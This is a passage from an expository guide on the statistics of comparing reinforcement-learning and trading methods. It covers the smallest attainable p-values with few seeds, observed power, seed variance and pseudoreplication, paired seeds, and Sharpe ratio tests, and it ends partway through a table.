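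An exact permutation test has the same limit. It compares the observed difference in means with the differences from every possible reassignment of the scores to the two methods, and with three runs each there are only 20 reassignments. In a paired test, if the two methods are equal, the difference within each pair is as likely to be positive as negative, so *n* pairs have 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of signs. Five pairs have 32 patterns, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625.

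| Design | Equally likely arrangements | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 runs against 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 runs against 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 runs against 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 5 pairs | 32 | 0.0625 |
| 6 pairs | 64 | 0.031 |
| 7 pairs | 128 | 0.016 |

*Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research* states that the Mann–Whitney test always gives a p-value above 0.05 when there are seven observations or fewer in total, however they are divided between the two groups. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, the test's power with two or three runs per method was zero even when the true difference was two standard deviations. Their permutation test sometimes found a significant difference with so few runs, but it produced far too many false positives, and they advise against using it with fewer than ten.

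If a test has too few runs to reach significance whatever the data, a non-significant result does not change the odds that the policies perform equally.

The limit also affects how to read significant results. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (Nath, D'Souza and colleagues, 2026) compares methods for learning a sequence of tasks on seven shared seeds, using an exact paired test. The paper's method beat a rival called MOSAIC in both early performance and time to the first reward, with p = 0.016 each time, the smallest value that seven pairs allow. The method therefore did better on all seven seeds by both measures, but the p-values cannot show which advantage is clearer.

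Correcting for multiple comparisons can lower the p-value required for significance below the smallest one the test can produce. *GoAnt* (Zhao and Sha, 2026) compares a system that searches for trading signals with ten baseline methods, using five seeds per method and the Mann–Whitney test. It applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction when comparing one method with all the baselines. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.005 for any difference to count as significant, but five runs against five cannot give a p-value below about 0.008. The corrected test therefore cannot find a significant difference between the system and any baseline, however large the system's advantage.

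Zhao and Sha do not mention this consequence, but they discuss the limits of five seeds more openly than most. They calculate the smallest possible p-value and explain that a paired test on five seeds could never reach significance. They also say that their own test requires the two sets of scores to separate completely, which is slightly too strict. Without the correction, the test can still reach significance when the scores overlap a little (p = 0.032 if two of the 25 pairings between runs go the other way). Their conclusion is right either way. They report unclear comparisons as inconclusive and write that "we do not read a failure to reject as evidence of equivalence".

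### Power calculated after the experiment

A researcher with a non-significant result might defend it by calculating the test's power afterwards. The usual calculation treats the observed difference and standard deviation as the true ones and computes how often the test would then reject the null hypothesis. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) call this observed power in *The Abuse of Power*. They found articles recommending power calculations after the experiment in 19 scientific journals, two of which required or requested them for non-significant results. Advocates reason that if the test had high power and still did not reject, the null hypothesis is probably true.

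This cannot work, because the p-value alone determines the observed power. For a one-sided test with a known standard error, let *z* be the observed difference divided by the standard error. The test rejects at the 0.05 level if *z* is above 1.645, so

$$\text{observed power} = \Phi(z - 1.645)$$

The p-value is 1 − Φ(*z*), so it also depends only on *z*. When the p-value is exactly 0.05, *z* is 1.645 and the observed power is 50%. Any larger p-value gives a lower observed power, so this test cannot produce the non-significant result with high observed power that advocates hope to find. In a two-sided test, the observed power at the threshold is only slightly above 50%.

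The DDPG miss rate of 51% is an example. Colas and colleagues calculated it from the observed difference of 1,382 points, which has a one-sided p-value of about 0.052. Since this is just above 0.05, the observed power had to be just below 50% and the miss rate just above it. The two-sided p-value is about 0.10, which in a large-sample test always corresponds to an observed power of about 38%, whatever the experiment compares. The DDPG calculation gave 37%. The miss rate helped Colas and colleagues plan a larger experiment, with the risks of relying on a pilot, but it added no information about the first five seeds beyond the p-value.

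Observed power also leads to backwards comparisons between experiments. If two experiments both fail to reject the null hypothesis, the one with the higher observed power has the lower p-value, so its data are stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. Anyone who reads high observed power as support for equality would take that same experiment as the better support. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

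Replication Index accepts the objection to estimating power from a completed study when the study is a single non-significant result, but argues that others have applied the objection too broadly. Estimates of power from many completed studies can show that a field has published more significant results than its studies could plausibly have produced. A difference of six standard errors in a single study is also strong evidence that the study had high power. Neither use helps to decide whether two methods with a non-significant difference perform equally.

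Power is more useful when calculated for a difference chosen for its practical importance, because it then does not depend on the observed difference. The University of Texas at Austin's *Common Misteaks* also notes that calculating power for the observed effect ignores practical significance. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) gives an example of reporting what a study can detect. It estimates that its experiments could detect differences of about 0.03 and bases no claim on a smaller one. The estimate is rough because it relies on the variation between only two control seeds, but readers can see from it which differences the study could easily have missed.

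Even this kind of power is a poor substitute for a finished experiment's results because it ignores the observed difference, which is also the reason for Greenland's warning. The five-seed DDPG test had about 93% power to detect a difference of 3,000 points and did not reject the null hypothesis, yet the 95% confidence interval includes 3,000. Hoenig and Heisey therefore recommend using confidence intervals to interpret a finished experiment and power only to plan the next one.

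A useful report of the five-seed comparison would give the estimated advantage of parameter noise, 1,382 points, with its confidence interval. It could add that the design reached 80% power only for differences of about 2,400 points or more, if the standard deviations were roughly right.

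## Which sources of variation does a comparison have to count?

The power of a test depends on the standard deviation between runs, but researchers can calculate a standard deviation by evaluating one policy repeatedly, evaluating several checkpoints from one training run, or training again with new seeds. A claim about training methods has to account for all the random variation that would arise if another laboratory repeated the whole experiment. That laboratory would use new seeds and new evaluation episodes, so both sources of variation matter, but enlarging an experiment does not reduce them equally.

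### Seed variance and evaluation noise

Suppose a researcher trains a method *n* times and evaluates each policy on *m* fresh episodes. A run's score then differs from the method's mean performance for two reasons. The seed produced a better or worse policy than average, and the policy had good or bad luck in its episodes. If σ²_seed is the variance in true performance between policies and σ²_ep is the variance between episodes of one policy, the mean score over all runs has the variance

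$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}$$

More runs reduce both terms, while more episodes per run reduce only the second. If two methods are trained independently, the variance of the difference between their means is the sum of the variances of the two means.

The five invented success rates for method A (81, 58, 74, 66 and 71) have a variance of about 75 squared percentage points. Luck in the 100 episodes accounts for about 21 of these, since a policy that succeeds 70% of the time has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 = 0.0021 in its average. The remaining 54 are seed variance, a standard deviation of 7.3 points between policies. With these values, the standard error of the method's mean would be:

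| Runs | Episodes per run | Seed variance term | Evaluation noise term | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 54 | 21 | 8.6 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 54 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 1 | unlimited | 54 | 0 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 50 | 27 | 21 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 27 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 100 | 11 | 4 | 3.9 |

Running a thousand more episodes for a single policy lowers the standard error from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and no number of episodes can bring it below 7.3. Adding a second seed instead lowers it to 6.1. Even splitting the original 100 episodes between policies from two seeds lowers the standard error more than adding a thousand episodes to one policy. A single run also gives no estimate of the seed variance, so a researcher would be unable to detect the problem from that run's data.

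A test doesn't need to separate the two terms. Knopov and Shvai derive the same decomposition for classifiers, with test images in place of episodes, and show that the ordinary sample variance of the run scores estimates the sum of the two terms. Welch's t-test on run scores therefore already includes the evaluation noise. Separating the terms is still useful for planning. When Knopov and Shvai compared two training methods for an image model, the choice of test images contributed about 14% of the estimated variance between runs. By that estimate, an unlimited test set would have lowered the standard deviation only from 0.0080 to about 0.0074.

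### Counting episodes as runs

Treating episodes as if they were independent runs is a form of false replication, which statisticians also call pseudoreplication. The pooled calculation divides the total variance between episodes by *nm*. The true variance of the mean is larger by the factor

$$1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}$$

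For method A, ρ is only about 0.026, because success or failure in a single episode depends mostly on luck. But the formula multiplies ρ by the number of episodes. With 100 episodes per run, the pooled standard error is about half as large as it should be, and with 1,000 it is about a fifth. A nominal 95% interval would contain the true value about 70% of the time with 100 episodes and 30% with 1,000. Adding episodes to each run improves the estimate slightly but makes the interval far too narrow.

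Pooling episodes across runs as if they were independent can make equal methods look different and different methods look equivalent. Suppose two methods both vary as much as method A, with five runs each and 1,000 episodes per run. The pooled 95% interval extends only 1.8 points to either side of the observed difference, but the true standard error of that difference is 4.7 points. If the methods are equal, the interval excludes zero in about 70% of experiments. If they instead differ by 5 points, a researcher who calls them equivalent whenever the interval lies entirely between −5 and 5 would do so in about 31% of experiments. With a correct 95% interval, this would happen in at most 2.5%.

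Knopov and Shvai simulated the effect of ignoring variation between training runs. They gave two methods the same true performance, scored all runs on the same 4,000 test items, and computed a nominal 95% interval by resampling the items while keeping the trained models fixed. When the standard deviation across seeds was 0.01, this interval contained the true difference of zero only about 53% of the time. Coverage was equally poor with 2 and 12 runs per method, because the interval narrowed as the estimate improved. The interval would be valid for comparing two particular trained models, but not the methods that produced them.

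Resampling the runs as well as the items raised coverage to about 84% with two runs per method and to 94–95% with five to eight. Coverage was still too low with two runs because resampling *n* values shrinks the estimated variance of their mean by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is one half when *n* is 2. When the seed variance was small, the intervals were too wide and covered the true value 98–100% of the time, because the method counted some of the item noise more than once.

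### When all runs share a test set

Most benchmarks score every run on the same items, and reinforcement learning researchers can evaluate every policy from the same starting states. The evaluation noise then no longer averages out over runs as in the formula above, since an unusually hard test set lowers every run's score. But if it lowers both methods' scores equally, the effect cancels in the difference between their means. For a comparison on that particular test set, the researcher only needs to count the observed variance between run scores.

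Adding a separate allowance for the choice of test items can greatly exaggerate the uncertainty. Knopov and Shvai analyzed 25 separately pretrained copies of the language model BERT on a sentiment test of 872 sentences. All 25 copies classified the same 82% of the sentences correctly, so their accuracies differed little. The variance from drawing new sentences would have been 3.6 times the observed variance between runs. In one planning calculation, adding that variance would have raised the required number of runs per method from 5 to 20.

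The conclusion then applies only to the shared test set. If that set happens to favor method A, more runs will not remove the advantage, and the variance between runs will not reveal it. Resampling the test items can account for luck in choosing them from a larger pool. Testing whether the result holds on other tasks requires other benchmarks.

The same reasoning applies to earlier stages of training. Knopov and Shvai also examined 125 BERT runs that used 25 pretraining seeds, with five fine-tuning seeds for each (fine-tuning is the later training on a specific task). The fine-tuning seed contributed more variance, but the pretraining seed accounted for about 38% of the total on two of the three tasks. A comparison that starts every run from one pretrained model leaves out the variance from pretraining. That is fine if the claim is about that model, but the result may not hold for another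 model pretrained with the same recipe.

### From single averages to intervals

Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) that an average of five runs can be misleading. They trained TRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, ten times on Half-Cheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, with a reported t statistic of −9.09 and a p-value of 0.0016.

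These figures are averages of t-tests over the whole training curve, so they do not describe a test on final scores. There are also 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some will put most of the good runs together. The experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often.

The same paper has an example of the opposite problem. On a simulated walking task, an algorithm called ACKTR had a mean return 44% higher than DDPG's, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.33). The 95% bootstrap interval for the difference ran from 81% lower to 112% higher, so the data gave little support for the claim that the algorithms performed equally.

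Colas and colleagues compared DDPG with itself and got a false positive (p = 0.031). The bootstrap interval of 259 to 1,564 points also excluded zero, but this added little evidence of a difference because both tests used the same ten scores. In their random splits of 42 runs from a single variant, Welch's test gave a false positive slightly more than 5% of the time with five runs per group.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied the problem on a larger scale using Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which most earlier papers had reported three or five runs. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on every game and scored each run over 100 episodes. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets of runs to see how much the published summaries, usually the median score across games, could vary. When they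 compared one algorithm, SPR, with itself, they could find an apparent difference of 20% in the median even with 100 runs.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting interval estimates instead of single averages or significance tests, partly because readers take a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Their bootstrap resamples the runs within each game and then recalculates the overall score. Because it combines runs from many games, it gave good intervals with as few as ten runs per game, but with three runs the intervals were too narrow. The set of 26 games stays fixed, so the interval describes performance on those games only.

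They also recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It varies less than the median and is less sensitive to outliers than the mean. But the dropped scores can matter for a claim of equivalence. On a single task, two methods could have the same interquartile mean even if one failed completely in a fifth of its runs.

### What researchers do now

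Papers differ widely in how many seeds they use and how they analyze them. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) compares variants on 50 shared seeds and computes its bootstrap intervals by resampling those seeds. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses between 8 and 24 seeds in its main experiments and compares methods seed by seed. In their workflow, Patterson and colleagues call for at least 15 runs per method, and more if the intervals are wide or overlap.

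Ten seeds can still leave considerable uncertainty. On the benchmark *CRAX*, the 95% interval averaged about ±90% of the mean score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest. One method could therefore be a fifth worse than another on the hardest tasks, and the difference could go undetected.

Some papers report confidence intervals that are too narrow for the number of runs. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) discusses the problem of having few seeds, but multiplies the standard error by 1.96 for any number of runs. For normally distributed scores, a nominal 95% interval calculated this way contains the true mean about 70% of the time with two runs, 81% with three and 88% with five. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, instead uses a value from the t-distribution that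 increases as the number of runs falls.

The choice of checkpoint can also add variation. In the study with 50 seeds, the returns of some deep learning variants still fluctuated late in training. Over the last 20 checkpoints of a typical run, their standard deviation was 5 to 21 points, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Scoring only the final checkpoint increased the spread of these variants' results across seeds. Averaging over several late checkpoints reduces this noise without new training runs, but the score then describes a series of policies instead of the single policy someone would use.

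### What a few runs reveal about their own spread

A confidence interval depends on the observed standard deviation, which is itself very uncertain with few runs. If run scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is:

| Runs | Lower end, as a multiple of the observed value | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 32 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
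| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

In the five-seed DDPG comparison, the scores with action noise had a standard deviation of 1,341 points, but the data were compatible with a true value anywhere from about 800 to 3,850. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison, which had two runs per method, one method's standard deviation was three times the other's (0.0107 against 0.0035), yet a test for unequal variances gave a p-value of about 0.4. Such data cannot show that one method is more reliable than another. The t-distribution allows for the uncertainty in an estimated standard deviation, but only if the scores are roughly normal.

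Real scores can be far from normally distributed. Knopov and Shvai examined 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their seeds. Most had similar accuracy, but a minority did markedly worse, and the worst was 8 percentage points below the median. Ten runs would include none of the worst 5% of seeds about 60% of the time. A small experiment therefore usually underestimates the spread, but occasionally includes a bad seed that makes the estimate much too large.

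Rare successes cause the same difficulty. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on arithmetic with randomly assigned rewards. Sixteen runs from the same starting model gained 4.5 percentage points on average, but the best run rose from 13.5% to 80% accuracy, so the other fifteen must have gained less than half a point on average. Anyone who had done only five of these runs would have had about a 69% chance of missing the best one, and would then probably have concluded that the training had almost no effect.

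Knopov and Shvai warn that this can lead to false claims of equivalence. Suppose method A always scores about 80, while method B scores about 80 in nine runs out of ten and zero in the tenth. Their true means differ by 8 points, but five runs of method B contain no failure 59% of the time. In those experiments the methods look alike, and the t-test gives a narrow interval for their difference because it estimates variation only from the observed scores.

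Colas and colleagues (2019) simulated how such distributions affect false positives. Welch's t-test was the most robust. With two-peaked scores, its false positive rate was slightly too high for fewer than about ten runs. When one method had a strongly skewed distribution, the rate could reach about 10% instead of 5%, even with many runs. The Mann–Whitney test had a higher false positive rate than Welch's when one distribution was skewed and the other symmetric, and the rate rose with more runs. Because the test uses only ranks, it can find a significant difference even when the methods are equal on the quantity of interest.

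The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it treats the observed runs as the whole distribution. With five runs per method, it understates the variance by a fifth, and it does not widen the interval as the t-distribution would. For normal scores, these two effects together would produce false positives about 12% of the time, close to the 10% Colas and colleagues found with real DDPG runs. In 2019 they raised their recommended minimum for the bootstrap from 20 runs to 50. Agarwal and colleagues also consider the bootstrap less useful for a few runs on a single task.

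More conservative intervals need many more runs. In an example by Patterson and colleagues, a method that makes few assumptions about the distribution needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between two algorithms, while the bootstrap needed 30.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can sometimes remove part of the seed variance by training both methods on the same seeds and analyzing the difference within each pair. If the scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation of *r* across seeds, the mean difference over *n* pairs has the variance

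$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

When the standard deviations are equal, pairing runs with correlation *r* multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − *r*. A correlation of 0.9 therefore gives the same precision as ten times as many independent runs, while a negative correlation makes the estimate less precise.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found large gains from pairing seeds in an economic simulation. A simulated government learned to set taxes for 100 households, with or without the option of paying a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions on the same 22 seeds under three government objectives. For output per person and wealth inequality, five of the six correlations between versions were above 0.9, and the sixth was 0.68.

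When the government's objective combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) by 0.039. The paired 95% interval for the change ran from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For output per person, both intervals included zero, but the paired interval was about a tenth as wide, so it ruled out far more of the possible gains and losses.

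Sharma suggests that training settled into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determined which one, and that the basic income only adjusted policy within that regime. The evidence is that policies from the same seed had much more similar effects on output than policies from different seeds.

Sharing a seed does not guarantee that two methods' results will be positively correlated. Knopov and Shvai compared small image classifiers on ten matched seeds and found a correlation of −0.23 between the results of two optimizers and −0.44 between those of two activation functions. With only ten pairs, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, so the data do not show that pairing usually reduces power. But if these correlations are accurate, the optimizer comparison would need 18 pairs to match the power of 14 independent runs per method, and the activation function comparison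 would need 14 pairs to match 10.

Two programs given the same seed may use its random numbers for different things. For example, if one algorithm draws an extra number early in training, every later number can serve a different purpose in the other. Some graphics processor calculations vary even when the seed is the same. Pairing is more likely to help when both methods share an important source of variation, such as the starting network or the random events in the environment. In the BERT comparison of two learning rates on the sentiment test, each pair shared a pretrained model, and the paired results had a correlation of 0.48.

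With few seeds, pairing widens the confidence interval when the correlation is zero, although Sharma writes that it has no drawback in that case. Five pairs leave only 4 degrees of freedom, compared with 8 for two independent groups of five with equal variances, so the threshold for the t statistic rises from 2.31 to 2.78. Pairing then narrows the interval only if the correlation is above about 0.3. If the five-seed DDPG scores had come from matched seeds with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would have fallen from 745 to about 539 points, and the difference of 1,382 would still not have been significant. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard error would have been about 279, and the difference would have been significant.

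Researchers should choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before they see the scores. If they run both and report the one that gives the result they want, they raise the risk of a false difference or a false equivalence. If they design the experiment around matched seeds, they should use the paired analysis even when the matched scores turn out to be negatively correlated, because an unpaired analysis would then make the interval too narrow.

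## Why is a missing difference especially weak evidence for trading policies?

Researchers who doubt a result on Half-Cheetah can train more policies and test them on as many new simulated episodes as they need. Trading researchers can also train more policies, but they have only one price history to test them on. A rally that suits one method raises the returns of all its runs, so training with extra seeds doesn't show how the method would have done in a different market.

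When two models are compared on the same test images, a researcher can limit the conclusion to those images. Limiting the conclusion to the test period is less useful in trading, because most people want to know which policy is likely to do better in future. The uncertainty therefore has to include the effect of luck in the test period.

### More seeds do not add market history

If daily returns are independent, an estimated annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1/√*Y*, where *Y* is the length of the test period in years. This is about 1.7 for a test of 91 trading days, or 0.36 years. Suppose a researcher trains a method *n* times and the daily returns of any two runs have a correlation of *r*. The average Sharpe ratio over the runs then has a variance of roughly

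$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{1}{Y}\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

The first term is the seed variance. The second is market luck, and part of it, *r*/*Y*, remains however many seeds are added. With a correlation of 0.5 over 91 days, market luck alone gives a standard error of 1.7 with one run, 1.3 with five and 1.2 with an unlimited number. Only a longer test period can reduce this error further. When two methods are compared, some of the luck cancels out if both respond to the market in the same way.

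*AI Trading's Alpha Singularity* presents Agora, a system in which language-model agents search for trading signals. Its authors work for Panda AI, the company that built Agora. They applied the same 30 signals, without retraining, to seven windows of up to six months between 2020 and 2026. The annual Sharpe ratio was 4.59 in the best window and 0.01 in the worst. (The average may be too high, because the system received coarse feedback from the years 2020 to 2025 during development.) The standard deviation across windows was 1.5, which is about what chance would produce if the true ratio never changed, since the standard error for a typical window of 114 trading days is also 1.5. A trading policy of constant quality can therefore look worthless in one half-year and excellent in another.

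### The standard test for two Sharpe ratios

The usual test for a difference between two Sharpe ratios comes from Jobson and Korkie (1981), with a correction by Memmel (2003). For independent, normally distributed returns, the estimated difference has the variance

$$\frac{1}{T}\left[2 - 2\rho + \frac{SR_1^2 + SR_2^2 - 2\,SR_1 SR_2\,\rho^2}{2}\right]$$

where *T* is the number of periods, ρ is the correlation between the two strategies' returns, and the Sharpe ratios are per period, so daily returns require daily ratios. The test divides the observed difference by the square root of this variance and compares the result with a normal distribution.

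The 2 − 2ρ term comes from uncertainty about the two mean returns. If the strategies rise and fall together, most of the market's noise cancels in the difference. The fraction comes from uncertainty about the two standard deviations and is usually tiny with daily data. An annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 is only 0.063 per day, which contributes 0.004 when squared. For annual ratios, the variance of the difference is therefore close to (2 − 2ρ)/*Y*.

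Take two strategies with true annual Sharpe ratios of 1.0 and 0.5, a gap that would matter to almost any investor. The power calculation for training runs works here too, with years in place of runs. A two-sided test at the 0.05 level has 80% power when the true difference is 2.80 standard errors, so the number of years has to be about

$$Y = \frac{2.80^2 \times (2 - 2\rho)}{0.5^2} \approx 31 \times (2 - 2\rho)$$

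At a correlation of 0.5 this gives 31 years, and at 0.9 about 6 years. The table also includes a smaller gap and the precision of a 91-day test.

| Correlation of returns | Years to detect 1.0 against 0.5 | Years to detect 1.0 against 0.8 | 95% interval after 91 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 393 | ±4.6 |
| 0.5 | 31 | 197 | ±3.3 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 79 | ±2.1 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 39 | ±1.5 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 20 | ±1.0 |

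If two policies' returns have a correlation of 0.5, equal Sharpe ratios in a 91-day test are still compatible with either policy's true Sharpe ratio being 3.3 higher. That difference is larger than the gap between an excellent fund and one that earns no more than cash.

Recording returns more often does not increase the power to detect a difference between two Sharpe ratios, as O’Connor (2024) shows in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*. Moving from monthly to daily data multiplies the number of observations by about 21, which divides the standard error by about √21. But the Sharpe ratio per period is also divided by about √21, and so is the difference between two of them. The difference therefore stays the same number of standard errors from zero.

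In one of O'Connor's examples, a portfolio has a true monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.15 and its benchmark has 0.10, or about 0.52 and 0.35 annualized. If their returns have a correlation of 0.8, a test for the difference has only 32% power with thirty years of monthly data and 78% with a century. A test of whether the portfolio's own Sharpe ratio differs from zero has 81% power after thirty years. Thirty years of data would therefore usually fail to show that the portfolio beats its benchmark, even though they would usually show that it beats cash.

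These calculations also assume that the strategies' returns behave the same way throughout. Over thirty years, interest rates, regulation and the other traders all change, so a test that uses enough history to gain power averages over market conditions that may no longer hold.

### A test for heavy tails and dependent returns

Real returns violate the test's other assumptions. Extreme daily returns are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and calm and turbulent days tend to cluster. Hedge funds, which often hold assets that seldom trade, also tend to have monthly returns that resemble the previous month's. Consecutive months then contain some of the same information, so the formula overstates how much evidence they provide.

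In *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) simulated pairs of strategies with equal true Sharpe ratios over 120 periods. At a nominal level of 5%, the Jobson–Korkie–Memmel test wrongly rejected equality in 5.0% of experiments with independent normal returns, but in 10.7% with heavy tails, about 7% with clustered volatility, and 14.5% with heavy tails and mild dependence between successive returns.

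The figures for heavy tails probably exaggerate the problem for an ordinary trading policy, because Ledoit and Wolf simulated both strategies with a Sharpe ratio of 1 per period. Heavy tails mainly make the estimates of the standard deviations less accurate, and those errors matter little at a daily ratio of 0.06. Dependence between successive returns, however, is harmful at any Sharpe ratio. With the simulated correlation of 0.2, the true variance of a mean return is about 1.5 times what the formula gives, so a valid test needs about 50% more data to reach the same power.

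Ledoit and Wolf's alternative is a bootstrap that resamples blocks of consecutive periods instead of single periods. The blocks preserve dependence over time, and keeping each period's two returns together preserves the correlation between the strategies. For each resampled history, the method calculates how many standard errors the new difference lies from the original one. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces the usual 1.96 in the confidence interval. The test's rejection rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.7% in all six simulated settings.

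The choice of test changed the conclusion for two pairs of real funds, each with ten years of monthly returns. For two Fidelity mutual funds, the p-value was 0.039 with the older test and 0.092 with the bootstrap. For two hedge funds, Coast Enhanced Income and JMG Capital Partners, the p-values were 0.010 and 0.294.

### O’Connor's objection

Ledoit and Wolf simulated only strategies with equal Sharpe ratios, so their simulations measured false positives but not power. O'Connor objects that their paper ignores power and recommends the bootstrap for small samples, where power is bound to be low. He also considers the paper's hedge funds an improper example because the correlation between their returns was 0.00.

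He then calculated the power for that pair from the bootstrap's own p-value. The observed monthly difference was 0.447. Under a normal approximation, a two-sided p-value of 0.294 puts it 1.05 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.43. Instead of plugging in the observed difference, which would have given the circular "observed power", he tried several hypothetical ones:

| True difference in monthly Sharpe ratio | Power |
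|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 47% |
| 1.0 | 65% |

Even the smallest of these is very large, since a monthly difference of 0.4 is roughly 1.4 when annualized. O'Connor used Ledoit and Wolf's code to compute a 95% confidence interval of −0.39 to 1.28 per month.

O'Connor is right about the omission and its practical effect. Readers who learn that a test "works well" with small samples may assume that it can also detect differences in them. One group he criticizes described the method as robust to "errors due to small samples" and applied it to 15 to 18 months of data. O'Connor's simulations confirm that the bootstrap adds no power. When the correlation between the portfolios was 0.85, both the bootstrap and the simple formula detected a given difference about 93% of the time with 360 observations, but only 15–20% of the time with 36.

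O'Connor's case against the hedge fund example is weaker. Ledoit and Wolf did not conclude that the two funds performed equally. They used the pair to show that the older test rejects equality too readily. A test with little power but a correct false positive rate is still a safe basis for claiming a difference when it finds one. O'Connor also doubts that the bootstrap has any advantage over simpler corrections for dependence, but in the simulations those corrections produced false positives 5–8% of the time, somewhat more than the bootstrap did. Ledoit and Wolf were concerned with false positives, whereas the main risk in claiming that two policies perform the same is the error O'Connor discusses, missing a real difference.

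*Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) includes both concerns in a list of five recurring mistakes: assuming that returns are independent and normal, and ignoring power and the minimum sample length. The other three are reporting a ratio without its statistical significance, reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and failing to correct for the number of strategies tried. The paper also derives an approximate formula for the uncertainty of an estimated Sharpe ratio when returns are both non-normal and dependent over time. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) does the same for a standard model of clustered volatility. Better formulas make the stated uncertainty more accurate, but they don't add data to a short history. An ADIA Lab summary of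 *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, therefore includes a "minimum track record length", the amount of data an analyst needs before trusting a result.

Low power can be a reason to relax the significance level. In a numerical example from Quantpedia's *Are Currently Used Significance Levels for Investment Strategies Too Strict?*, a test at the 0.05 level misses more than 71% of the strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is below 1. According to the article, the best compromise between false positives and missed strategies in that example is a false positive rate of about 30%.

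### Non-significant results in fund research

O'Connor names three groups of studies that he thinks went wrong by neglecting power, the first of which concerns hedge funds. Auer and Schuhmacher (2013) compared 4,322 hedge funds with indices of similar funds and reported that only a small fraction significantly outperformed. Some funds had barely more than two years of returns. With 25 monthly returns and a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval for a difference in annual Sharpe ratio is about ±1.4, so most funds with a real advantage would not have shown a significant one.

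The second group studies investments that meet environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards. Tavares and Caldeira (2023) modified 12 market indices to meet these standards and found a significant difference for three, using about ten years of data. Torricelli and Bertelli (2022) found that two of 24 differences were significant, using the 15 to 18 months of data mentioned above. In the third group, Opdyke (2007) compared 20 similar mutual funds over three years and found no significant difference in 122 of the 190 pairs.

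The charge fits some of these studies better than others. Auer and Schuhmacher's sentence is literally true, but it can lead readers to conclude that few hedge funds are better than their index, which the tests could not establish. Tavares and Caldeira wrote that they could not say there was any difference, which fairly describes a non-significant result. Opdyke's mistake, as O'Connor describes it, was to take the significant results among the best funds as proof that the test had good power in general. O'Connor also infers low power largely from his expectation that the true differences were small. If they were, the test did have low power, but many of the differences may also have been too small for investors to care about.

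To separate these possibilities, O'Connor proposes a second test after any non-significant result. The analyst chooses the smallest improvement that would matter in practice and tests the null hypothesis that the true improvement is at least that large. The test rejects this hypothesis if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval lies below the chosen value. He then "accepts" the original non-significant finding, meaning that a worthwhile improvement is unlikely. The probability of wrongly accepting it is at most 2.5%, whatever the power of the first test.

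He applied the second test to the published results, with a smallest worthwhile improvement of about 0.14 in annual Sharpe ratio. It accepted 13 of 47 non-significant findings (the numbers he gives for the separate studies add up to 46):

| Study | Length of data | Non-significant findings tested | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opdyke | 3 years | 15 | 0 |
| Torricelli and Bertelli | 15–18 months | 22 | 6 |
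| Tavares and Caldeira | about 10 years | 9 | 7 |

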